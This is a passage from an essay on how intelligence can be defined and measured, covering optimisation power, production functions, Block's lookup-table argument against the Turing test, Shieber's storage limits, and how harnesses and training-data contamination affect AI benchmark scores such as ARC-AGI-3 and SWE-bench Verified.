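The essay's author answered that this works for money but less well for strength and charisma, which people usually consider part of a person. The commenter accepted that an algorithm might count as charismatic if it has social skills or learns them easily. But an algorithm can't be physically strong, so strength has to count as part of the environment. The author agreed that the definition works with these assumptions, but noted that Legg and Hutter's collection gives the definition without them. For a person, the assumptions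 are also somewhat arbitrary, because reasoning depends on the body as much as lifting does.

The formal definition therefore resolves the objection about money, but it doesn't account for another resource, computing power. A policy specifies what an agent does, not how much computing it needs to choose its actions. AIXI has the highest possible score partly because it can use unlimited computing power without lowering its score.

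The essay suggests a different way to separate intelligence from other advantages. Intelligence helps an agent choose or develop plans that suit its values and then carry them out, while money and charisma mainly help with carrying them out. For example, a philanthropist might fund a school programme that, unknown to her, makes pupils learn less. She would do more harm if she had more money, but might stop if she understood schools better.

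This matches ordinary usage well, though money can also buy plans. If the philanthropist hires an excellent adviser and follows the advice, her choices improve, even if she understands schools no better than before. We can't tell whether she or the adviser deserves the credit without knowing how the decision was made. The proposal is therefore somewhat closer to a capacity-based definition, since it treats planning as special among the causes of success.

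### Forty bits from a slip of paper

A reader of Yudkowsky's proposal to measure optimisation power imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein, who doesn't know the password, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

Suppose there are 2^40 possible passwords, or about a trillion, and only one opens the account. Someone hands the man a slip of paper with the right one, and he types it in. A random guess would succeed only once in 2^40 attempts, so his optimisation power is

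−log₂(1 ÷ 2^40) = 40 bits.

A codebreaker who works out the password from the owner's diary also gets 40 bits, and so does a thief who guesses it by typing a random string. If all three were tested on a new account, the thief would almost certainly fail, and so would the man with the slip, unless someone told him the new password too.

Universal intelligence handles this case better. The program for an environment that contains the account must include the password, and a random password adds about 40 bits to its length. This divides the environment's weight by about a trillion, so knowing that one password from the start hardly raises an agent's total. But if the account holds a billion dollars, the man can use the money for almost anything in the real world.

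Another solution is to change the default outcome used to measure optimisation power. An observer could compare the man with other people who have the same slip of paper, instead of with a random typist. If half of them would log in, he gets 1 bit.

For other kinds of knowledge, this correction removes too much. A doctor recognises a rare disease because she has studied for years. Compared with people who know everything she knows, she may get almost no credit for her diagnosis, yet many people count knowledge as part of intelligence. She also got much of her knowledge from teachers and books, just as the man got his from the slip. But it seems to matter that she had to understand and remember what she read, and can apply it to patients that no book describes. An observer could test for this by giving her new cases, but one correct diagnosis would not show it.

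### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence requires optimisation to be efficient, so he suggested dividing a system's optimisation power by the resources it used. One reason was that natural selection has produced eyes and wings but took billions of years to do it. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he argues that human engineers would far surpass biology if they had 3.85 billion years and could run 10^44 experiments.

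Dividing bits by attempts does help with brute force. A computer that tries passwords at random without repeating any will need about 550 billion attempts on average. If the codebreaker's reading of the diary leaves only a thousand candidates, she will need about 500. Both end up with 40 bits, but she gets 0.08 bits per attempt and the computer gets practically none.

But the man with the slip of paper needs only one attempt. He gets 40 bits per attempt, 500 times as many as the codebreaker, so dividing by attempts makes the original problem worse.

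One could count the slip as a resource, but it is hard to say how much it should count. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposed defining a resource as anything that can serve several goals but is no longer available for the others once an agent has used it for one. Money and computing time fit this definition, but a password and most other knowledge do not, because using them doesn't use them up. An efficiency score based on this definition would therefore ignore the password that let the man succeed.

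### Hanson's production function

The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense. He recommended a production function, which economists use to describe how the output of a farm or factory depends on inputs such as land, labour and machines. With enough data, they can estimate each input's marginal effect (mathematically, a partial derivative), which is how much output would change if that input increased and the others stayed the same.

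The following production function and all its numbers are invented. Two agents search for good solutions to a problem, and the output is optimisation power in bits:

bits = k + g × hours + 10 × library

Here k is what the agent can do before it starts computing, g is what it gains from each hour of computing, and "library" is 1 if the agent can use a reference library and 0 otherwise. Agent A has k = 20, g = 2 and a library. Agent B has k = 0, g = 6 and no library. Both compute for five hours.

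| Agent | Bits after 5 hours | Bits per hour | Extra bits from a sixth hour | Bits after 5 hours without a library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 6 | 6 | 30 |

A ranks first on the ratio of output to computing time, with 8 bits per hour against B's 6, but B ranks first on marginal effect because another hour would give it three times as many extra bits as it would give A. A's lead in the ratio comes entirely from the library, and without it they tie.

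Yudkowsky accepted that his method, dividing bits by computing steps, was naive. He wrote that if one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion steps and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratio is the same but the minds may not be equally well designed. He suspected the second was probably better, since doubling the bits means finding a vastly rarer solution. But he asked whether Hanson's partial derivative was much less naive, since it also divides an output by a resource.

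In the invented example, this measure is less naive in one respect, because it does not attribute to computing time what A gets from its library and head start. But it measures only what another hour of computing would add. A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply thought this might be one aspect of intelligence and called it scalability, since minds differ in whether they can use extra resources. A person with ten times as many memories, for example, might be overwhelmed.

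Yudkowsky was willing to accept a comparison instead of a numerical score. One system would count as more intelligent than another if it did better with the same resources. This comparison can be inconclusive. If neither A nor B has a library, A is ahead for the first five hours and B is ahead after that, so neither is better overall.

A production function also doesn't identify which of its parts is intelligence. In the example, intelligence could be k, which might represent knowledge, or g, which might represent clever methods or merely a fast computer. Hanson considered this a particular challenge. Researchers have studied how people's performance varies with IQ when their other inputs are fairly normal, but he thought even that was hard and did not see how to extend it to arbitrary systems.

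### Inputs without prices, agents without known goals

Economists can add up inputs as different as flour, rent and wages because they all have prices. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work for intelligence. Much of what a mind uses and produces is information, and a second copy of a file adds almost nothing to the value of the first. If a writer draws on a thousand memories to produce one essay, no market price measures the resources she has used.

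Yudkowsky objected that even where prices exist, relying on them leaves the problem of valuation to hedge funds, and if the hedge funds are stupid, the valuations will be too. Prices are especially unhelpful for measuring the intelligence of a whole economy, because a more intelligent economy might value the same resources very differently.

He also wanted to recognise intelligence by observing a system, without assuming what it wants. Suppose an observer finds that an AI treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing power. Memory may be twice as useful for its goal, or the AI may be bad at using its processors. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had pointed out that a well-designed AI should divide its resources so that moving a unit from one task to another never increases its expected utility. If the observer can assume this balance, they can infer from the AI's choices what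 each resource is worth to it. But the assumption is false for an AI that divides its resources badly, and a measure of intelligence should be able to detect bad allocation.

A production function for a particular task also leaves out ways of avoiding the task, which intelligent agents often find. For example, a function for how quickly a clerk copies letters by hand would not measure the clerk's ability to think of using carbon paper.

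These are good reasons to doubt that a production function could measure an unknown system's intelligence in uncontrolled settings. They are much weaker in an experiment, where researchers choose the task and can change one input at a time.

### Are cognitive abilities tools as well?

Magnus Vinding, in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017), doubts that an agent's thinking can be cleanly separated from its other advantages. He was responding to the claim that intelligence is people's only advantage over lions. He points out that a clever person without arms or legs could think about what they lacked but could not fend off a lion. He attributes people's advantage to a combination of tools, including upright walking, hands, vocal cords and a brain that can absorb culture.

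Vinding counts the brain's own abilities as tools too. In his account, RNA built DNA and DNA built brain structures, but none of these is a "special intelligence thing" above the rest that uses them. He writes that he could be considered an "intelligence eliminativist", someone who thinks there is no intelligence beyond a large collection of tricks. This view makes him sceptical of a sudden explosion in machine intelligence.

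He is right that an ability can have many parts. A mathematical genius may be hopeless with people, so cognitive abilities don't all lie on one scale. Some cases are also hard to classify. For example, people with poor memories can use a notebook to do what others do from memory.

The distinction between cognitive abilities and other tools can still be useful. A carpenter uses both a hand and a hammer to drive in nails, but keeps only the hand after changing jobs. Similarly, we can ask what a person could still do with someone else's money, equipment and friends. If the elder sister swapped bakeries with the younger for a year, she would leave her shop and oven behind but keep her ability to plan. Some cases would be borderline, such as habits that only work in a familiar kitchen, but we would still learn a lot about why she earned more.

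Vinding himself distinguishes cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve goals, and calls them one subset of the things that help people achieve goals. He also grants that differences in IQ clearly matter in many contexts. He compares IQ to a country's gross domestic product, a single informative number that depends on countless things. But economic output is real, however complex the economy that produces it. His argument works against people who treat intelligence as one indivisible cause of success, but it does not prevent anyone from separating reasoning and memory from tools and money.

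With people, the swap leaves reasoning and memory together because both are in the same head. Developers of AI systems can separate them, and the score then depends on which ones they count as part of the system.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and goal by trial and error, and is scored on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the same AI model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

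The difference came from the harness, the software that shows a language model the game and carries out its moves. A model like GPT-6 Astra needs this software because it takes in text and produces text. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness determines which tools the model can use, what information it keeps between requests and how it handles long records. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations to fit within the model's input limit.

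Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported how much these features helped an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and it lost the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also found a large effect.

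The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that ARC Prize defended leaving out company-specific settings on the grounds that this keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Its figure of 62.7% is the right one for comparing models. The corresponding score for GPT-5.6 Sol is 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives 30.16% for that Anthropic model. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, but the results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) come from tests of professional and everyday work, not from ARC-AGI-3.

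Neither score measures the model alone, because the model can't play without some harness. Astra scored 62.7% with very limited memory and 99.9% with the memory features its developer provides. The adapter lets the model use more of its own earlier work but doesn't solve puzzles itself. The people ARC Prize tested could also remember their thinking from earlier moves, so the higher score is arguably the fairer one for comparing Astra with people.

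ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did before each answer, which provides a small production function with two inputs.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Going from no reasoning with the Standard harness to maximum reasoning with the adapter adds 63.4 points. If the harness changes first, it adds 61.5 points and reasoning adds 1.9. If reasoning changes first, it adds 27.5 points and the harness adds 35.9. Part of this difference arises because a score of 96.7% leaves little room for improvement. Since the split depends on which change comes first, there is no single answer to how many points are due to reasoning.

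Dividing by cost doesn't remove the effect of the harness either. Astra's best run with the adapter scored 1.6 times as high as its best run with the Standard harness, and because it also cost less, its score per dollar was 2.2 times as high. Comparing efficiency with people is harder still, because the human cost differs by a factor of about 19,000 depending on whether it includes the person's time or only the brain's energy. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game before bonuses, but it estimates that the electricity to power a brain for that long would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

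Other harnesses do more than preserve memory. NVIDIA reported that its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%, and attributed the result to the design of the whole system. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools. The harness provided the ability to run programs, but Astra wrote the maze solver itself. In that respect it is more like the codebreaker who worked out the password than the man who read it from a slip of paper.

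## When a lookup table gives the same answers

The man with the slip of paper would fail if the password changed. If he had a book listing every account's password for every future day, no change would catch him out, although he would still only be looking things up. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds conversations this way. It would reply to anything as sensibly as an intelligent person, but Block thought it obvious that it would have no intelligence at all.

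### From Turing's test to a definition

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms, and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that within about fifty years a machine would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. In a 1952 radio discussion, he described a jury that judges many times and sometimes questions a man instead of a machine, so that its members can't just answer "machine" every time.

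Turing thought that success in the game would show that a machine can think, but that a machine might also think so differently from people that it would fail. He therefore did not mean the game as a definition. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, adds that Turing designed one of the first chess programs, so he surely believed that a program could act intelligently without being able to talk.

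Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses two comparisons to explain why people disagree about the Turing test. People who reject the test think that intelligence is like an illness, which a pupil can fake by coughing because a cough is only a sign of the germ that causes the illness. People who accept the test think that intelligence is like fluency in Italian, which nobody can fake by speaking perfect Italian for an hour, because fluency consists in speaking the language well.

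Block rejects the test, but he first looks for the best definition of intelligence its supporters could give. If intelligence just means passing the test, a machine that types at random and passes by luck is intelligent. Block therefore considers what the machine would do if someone gave it the test, whether or not anyone does.

The definition also shouldn't depend on the judge, who can mistake a simple program for an intelligent one or reject an intelligent machine because of its mechanical style. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist with about 200 lines of code. It looked for words such as "father" and answered with a stock question about fathers, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block removes the judge and supposes that somebody has defined which replies are sensible.

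The last change deals with people who could reply sensibly but don't, because they are paralysed or don't want to. In Block's final version, intelligence (or at least conversational intelligence) is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Despite the word "capacity", this defines intelligence by behavioural ability, meaning what a system would say if it had a reason to answer and its body worked. It doesn't specify how the system finds the answer.

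### How Block's machine works

Block's machine meets this definition in four steps.

1. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour. The list is finite, because there are only so many things one can type in that time.
2. The programmers keep the conversations in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible, and record them on tape.
3. When the judge types a first sentence, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence.
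4. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is over.

In an example from McDermott, the judge remarks that it is sunny, and the machine replies, "Gee, the forecast was for rain." The judge then admits lying about the sun. The machine looks for a recorded conversation with these three remarks in order and finds one that continues, "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" The reply is apt and even funny, but the machine found it only by matching strings of letters.

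Block also describes a smaller version, which stores one reply to each possible opening, then one reply to each possible answer from the judge, and so on, in a branching tree. If the judge could choose from only ten remarks at each turn, three turns would need 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 stored replies, and a hundred turns would need more than 10^100.

The table must also include the timing of each reply. McDermott imagines a judge who asks for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203. A person would probably take longer over the division, so the judge would recognize a machine that answered both at the same speed. McDermott adds that the machine works only if the test has a fixed time limit and judges don't compare notes, because they might notice that the same table produced all their conversations.

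### Why behavioural ability does not exclude it

Unlike Ana after her lucky checkmate, Block's machine would do just as well the next time. Most of its tape consists of replies to things no judge will ever say, so it would have answered those sensibly too.

Block suggests that the programmers might record what his Aunt Bertha would say. If they did this perfectly, she and the machine would have the same policy for any typed conversation of up to an hour. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, both would therefore earn the same expected reward in every environment that consists of such a conversation.

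Block thinks the same method could produce a robot that behaves like a person in every situation. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only a finite number of such pictures are possible, so only a finite number of sequences of them can occur in a given time. Programmers could in principle store a response to each sequence. Nobody would call the Martians unintelligent because of their eyes, so an intelligent being can have a finite number of possible experiences in a finite time.

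Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. This view doesn't require intelligent beings to think as people do. If Martians wrote good scientific papers and made enjoyable films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. Psychologism excludes only certain kinds of process, such as searching an enormous list for a match.

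Block admits that he can't say exactly what the lookup-table machine lacks. He calls it "richness" of information processing, which he suggests may involve general principles of learning and problem solving. In his defence, one can refute a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better definition. The comparison works only for people who find the machine as obviously unintelligent as a paper clip is lifeless. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

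As long as the test stays within the hour, a judge couldn't expose the machine by asking about current events, even though the table contains no news from after it was finished. Block answers that an intelligent castaway who has spent 25 years on an island wouldn't know the news either. The judge could tell the castaway what has happened and ask for an opinion, but the table already includes every conversation in which a judge does this.

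### Whose intelligence the answers show

Block writes that his machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. He compares this to a man, Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he seems to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters are really playing each other.

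Block does not think this makes every program unintelligent just because people wrote it. He argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though engineers gave it those methods, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own and not the parents'. The lookup table is different because people worked out each of its answers beforehand.

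A defender of output-based definitions might accept that the intelligence lies in the programmers and conclude that sensible conversation is still a reliable sign of intelligence somewhere. The test would then detect intelligence without defining which system has it, since a radio also produces sensible replies if there is an intelligent person at the other end.

The reply also depends on how the table came about. In a footnote, Block says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the tape. There would then be no programmers for the intelligence to belong to, so they cannot be essential to his argument. His real objection is to how little the machine does when it answers.

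McDermott challenges this part of the argument by supposing that cognitive scientists had written a program that models a human mind, a possibility he thinks nobody can currently rule out. Programmers often make a program faster by replacing a calculation with stored results. For example, a program that squares the numbers from 1 to 10 could store the list 1, 4, 9 and so on instead of multiplying. In principle, an automatic procedure could turn the whole model of the mind into a table of replies in the same way. No one would have to think up the replies, and the table would just be an optimised version of the original program. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original with mental states should credit the table with them too, so nobody can just assume that the table is unintelligent.

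His argument shows that the objection "it only looks things up" is hasty, because the search program is trivial but the table is not. However, the argument assumes that optimisation preserves intelligence as well as answers. To make the table, the procedure has to determine what the model would say in every possible conversation. If that takes thought, the thinking happens before the test. Similarly, a student who solves every exercise at home and copies the solutions from her notes in the exam did her thinking before the exam.

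### A table too large for the universe

The most obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Shieber estimates that English carries about five bits of information per word and people speak about 200 words a minute. One minute of conversation therefore contains about 1,000 bits, so there are about 2^1000, or 10^301, conversations of that length. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could store a trillion trillion conversations, all of them together could hold only a tiny fraction of the total.

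Block knew that the table would be impossibly large, and quoted an estimate of 10^1500 strings for an hour-long conversation. He argued that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Defining a widow as a woman who wears black would be wrong even in a village where only widows wear black, because an unmarried woman could wear it too. Similarly, if intelligence is the ability to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that ability must be logically impossible, so showing that the machine is too big to build doesn't rescue the definition.

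McDermott cites the philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot, who respond that Turing did not need such a strong claim. He wanted a practical test, so it was enough if every machine that passes in the real world can think. Such a test can identify thinking without defining it, just as black clothes in the village are an excellent way to recognise a widow even though they don't define one.

Block also argued that the machine might be physically possible. If matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible, a tape of any length could fit in a space the size of a human head. Shieber replied that, according to current physics, the surface area of a region limits how much information the region can hold, however finely the matter inside is divided.

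Block's other suggestion was to require only that the machine do as well as people do in a long test, where they get bored, misread questions and talk about whatever comes to mind. Such a machine could combine a smaller table with tricks like ELIZA's, and it might be feasible. But the more it relies on rules that apply to many conversations, the less it resembles the original machine, and the less obvious it is that it has no intelligence.

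### What a pass is evidence of

The size of the table doesn't by itself show that a machine that passed a test did more than look up answers. A machine containing only a recording of one successful conversation would need very little storage, and it would pass if the judge happened to say exactly the right things. Shieber's argument therefore needs a second step, from the conversations judges actually have to those they could have had.

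He compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red area of unknown size. If three out of four darts land on red, the red area might still be small. But if 75 out of 100 do, it almost certainly covers more than half the board. Similarly, suppose a machine can reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations, and judges pick *k* conversations at random. The probability that it will do well in more than three quarters of them is less than

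e^(−*k*/16).

This chance is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. So if a machine does this well in many tests, we can be practically certain that it could handle at least half of all possible conversations. A table for half of the one-minute conversations would still need 2^999 entries. Unless the machine is larger than the universe, it must be producing its replies in a way that takes less storage than a table.

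To work out how long a test would need to be to rule out a lookup table, Shieber deliberately overestimated how much information the universe can hold. He allowed one bit for every cube with sides of 10^−35 metres, the smallest length physicists think is meaningful, and rounded the total up to 10^200 bits. This is enough to store every conversation of about 140 words, which takes less than a minute to speak. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the test would need about 800 words, or four minutes.

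Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowered the limit further by accounting for the time needed to fetch an answer. With his more precise figures, the original limit is 37 seconds. But no signal travels faster than light, so an answer stored more than 37 light-seconds away couldn't arrive before the test was over. A store with a radius of 37 light-seconds holds less, which lowers the limit to 27 seconds regardless of the size of the universe, and repeating the calculation hardly changes it. A ball-shaped machine with a radius of one mile, storing a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, could pass a test of less than six seconds, or about 19 words. Shieber writes in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) that a test of a few seconds "is no Turing Test at all."

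These calculations rule out only machines that store every reply. Shieber does not claim to have proved that a machine that passes the test is intelligent, and he accepts that there may be other arguments against the test. He also agrees with Block that it is logically possible for an unintelligent machine to pass. But he adds that, in the real world, behaviour can provide information about internal processes, so judges can tell that a machine isn't a lookup table without opening it.

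The judge needs to be free to ask anything. If a judge asks only questions that the machine's builders have prepared for, the transcript may look impressive but is almost no evidence of the machine's general ability. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo". Someone who only reads the transcript can't tell whether the judge chose the questions freely, so the test is convincing mainly to the judge.

### Counting the table as intelligent

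Another response is to accept that Block's machine is intelligent. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to produce further examples of a concept from given ones. Given a horse as an example of a means of transport, an intelligent system might produce a car. Ng says that systems relying on memorisation or exhaustive lists can count as intelligent, as long as their outputs fit the concept.

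Ng measures this with a set of judges, who may be people or programs. Each judge rates the original examples and the system's products from 0 to 1, and the score is the largest difference any judge finds between the two groups. A system is intelligent with respect to the concept if this difference is no greater than a chosen tolerance. Suppose one judge gives human replies an average of 0.80 for sounding human and a machine's replies 0.77, while a second judge gives them 0.90 and 0.82. The largest difference is 0.08, so the machine qualifies at a tolerance of 0.1 but not at 0.05. If the concept is human language and the judges are people, the result is a version of Turing's test.

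This definition is consistent, and Block's machine is no counterexample to it. But the formula doesn't require the products to be new. A photocopier would get a perfect score, because judges who rate each item separately would find no difference between exact copies and the originals. Ng also accepts a species producing offspring, or a company producing goods under one brand, as a valid expression of intelligence. Something can be intelligent in this sense whether or not it can do more than repeat what it was given. Ng treats the ability to move on to new concepts as a separate dimension.

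### Measuring how answers grow with storage

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, takes the opposite view of stored answers. His measure, intelligence density, is

log₂ N ÷ C,

where N is the number of independent outputs that a system can produce and C is the length, in bits, of a full description of the system, including its program and data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. For multiplication, Choi simply counts the pairs of numbers that the system can multiply.

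A table of products up to 10 × 10 has 100 entries of 7 bits each, so it takes 700 bits. The usual school method for multiplying longer numbers needs this table and, in Choi's estimate, about 100 bits of rules. His formula gives the following densities.

| System | What it can multiply | Description | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of 100 products | One-digit numbers | 700 bits | 0.0095 |
| Table of 10,000 products | Two-digit numbers | 140,000 bits | 0.000095 |
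| Table of 100 products plus rules | Two-digit numbers | 800 bits | 0.017 |
| Table of 100 products plus rules | 100-digit numbers | 800 bits | 0.83 |

The density of the pure table falls as the numbers get longer, because each new answer takes up more space. The density of the rules rises without limit, because the same 800 bits produce more and more answers. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without bound, and memorises it if the description has to grow with the number of answers. He calculates that Block's machine would have a density of about 10^−400 even if its conversations were only 100 words long.

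Choi's test allows some stored answers. A child who has memorised the multiplication tables still knows how to multiply, provided the child also has a rule for longer numbers. The memorised products make the child faster but require a slightly longer description. On one-digit numbers alone, the table has a higher density without the rule than with it. Choi therefore tests whether the density keeps growing, not how high it is at any one point.

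Choi's definition depends on more than outputs, since two systems with the same answers over a finite range can differ in whether they know the subject. In his sense, a short program that adds numbers knows addition, but a circuit that gives the same answers for numbers of up to 64 digits does not, because longer numbers would require a larger circuit. Block discussed a similar amendment, suggested by Daniel Dennett, requiring an intelligent system to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that anyone who adds such a condition has accepted his main point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system, and this reply also applies to Choi's definition.

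Choi's measure also does not depend on whether the outputs are correct. He writes that a system with growing density but wrong answers would be a powerful but poorly calibrated generaliser, not an unintelligent one. He classifies large language models as systems that know, since a finished model has a fixed size and can produce an unlimited number of independent outputs. But a model of fixed size could also produce an unlimited number of new mistakes. Finding out whether its answers are right, and whether it worked them out or remembered them, requires testing it.

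### Language models and the argument from performance

No language model is a complete lookup table. Choi puts the number of parameters in a model, the numbers that training adjusts, at about 10^12. That is far too few to store a reply to every one-minute conversation, but more than enough to store the answers to a published test. A model can therefore have general methods for most conversations and still have memorized the questions on a test of its intelligence.

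In 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that the best language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. Subasioglu and Subasioglu later revised their 2025 paper, *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, to respond to the article. They say that Chen and colleagues rely on a cascade of evidence, a series of increasingly demanding levels of performance, rather than one decisive test. Chen and colleagues concede that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose, but hold that performance, not mechanism, should settle the question.

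There is a good case for this approach. People recognise intelligence in colleagues without knowing how their brains work, and a wide range of difficult tasks is harder to prepare for than a single exam. Shieber's calculation also supports it, as long as the questions are new and the judges can ask about anything, because a model that does well under those conditions can't simply be looking up whole conversations.

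Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that a cascade shows general intelligence only if each test measures the ability it is meant to measure, which researchers have disputed for many well-known benchmarks. As evidence, they cite ARC-AGI-2, a test that its developers built to resist memorisation, on which models that had mastered the previous version scored only a few per cent. GPT-6 Astra has since scored far higher than that on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, even with the Standard harness. This result removes one reason for thinking that the models could do well only on familiar material, though it doesn't show that the tests measure general intelligence.

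Their stronger objection is that a score reflects both a system's ability and its past exposure to the material. An intelligent adult who has never studied chemistry will fail a chemistry exam, and nobody will take this as a sign of low intelligence. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, or its training data may not have covered the subject. If it succeeds, the training data may have contained the questions. Subasioglu and Subasioglu note that test questions appear in training data, and that outsiders can't calculate how much this raises scores because the data are neither public nor fixed. François Chollet tries to avoid this problem by measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills.

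This is a serious objection to scores on old, public tests and a weaker one to scores on new questions, although even a new question may resemble something in the training data. Subasioglu and Subasioglu say that any test of current performance inherently mixes ability with exposure. That is true, but exams for people mix them too, and examiners can still learn a great deal by controlling what the candidates have seen.

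They also draw the opposite conclusion from the admission that nobody knows how the abilities arose. They argue that researchers who can't explain what their systems do have no principled way to decide what to work on next. This may be a good reason to study mechanisms, but it doesn't refute Chen and colleagues. A model could have general intelligence, in the sense of a broad behavioural ability, even if nobody can yet describe the mechanism, just as opium put people to sleep before anyone knew about receptors. If "general intelligence" means particular cognitive capacities instead, performance is only indirect evidence of them, and what the models remember from training matters much more.

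### When a test score is wrong in both directions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies used for years to compare their models. The model receives a program and a description of a fault to repair, and automatic tests check the repair. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit which found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that some of the tests rejected correct solutions.

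The faults in the benchmark came from public software projects whose programmers had already published the repairs. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, which may include those repairs, so a model may reproduce a repair from its training text without anyone having intended to cheat. This makes the score too high as a measure of the ability to solve new problems, while tests that reject correct solutions make it too low. Block found the same two weaknesses in human judges, who may mistake ELIZA for an intelligent machine or reject an intelligent machine because of its style.

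Memorized answers raise a benchmark score and faulty tests lower it, so the two errors can offset each other. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and two models could each solve half of any new set. The first model memorized the fixes for 20 of the problems during training. Another 20 problems have faulty tests that reject anything either model writes.

| Problems | First model | Second model |
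|---|---|---|
| 20 that the first model saw in training | 20 | 10 |
| 20 with faulty tests | 0 | 0 |
| 60 others | 30 | 30 |
| Score | 50 | 40 |

The first model's score of 50% matches its true success rate on new problems only because two errors cancel out. It gains ten points from memorized answers and loses ten because the faulty tests reject correct repairs. The second model appears to be worse, and nobody could tell from the scores alone that it has the same ability.

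If both errors affect the same problem, a test can even favour a model that remembers the answer over one that works it out. Suppose a test accepts only repairs that give a new function the name the original programmers chose, but the description of the fault doesn't mention that name. A model that works out a correct repair will probably choose another name and fail, while one that remembers the original repair will pass.

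New, unpublished problems would prevent the models from remembering the answers, but the tests could still be faulty. To find those faults, somebody has to read the rejected solutions and check whether they work.

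## Definitions by cognitive capacity and how they are tested

Under a capacity-based definition, scores like those of the two coding models are only evidence of reasoning, memory or learning. Nobody can observe a capacity directly, so people can cite one after the event without explaining anything, as Molière's candidate did when he said opium causes sleep because it has the power to do so. The usefulness of such a definition depends largely on how its supporters find out who has the capacity.

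### The general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests have little in common. Charles Spearman reported this pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold, in 1904. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) puts the average correlation between different abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

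Spearman's explanation was a single quantity, *g*, that contributes to performance in every test. It is a latent variable, which means that researchers do not observe it but infer it from the pattern of scores. In the simplest version, a person's score in a test is

score = loading × *g* + a part specific to that test,

where the loading is a number for how strongly the test depends on *g*. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another and all scores are in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Four invented tests show the result.

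| Test | Loading | Correlation with vocabulary | Correlation with matrices | Correlation with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | – | – | – |
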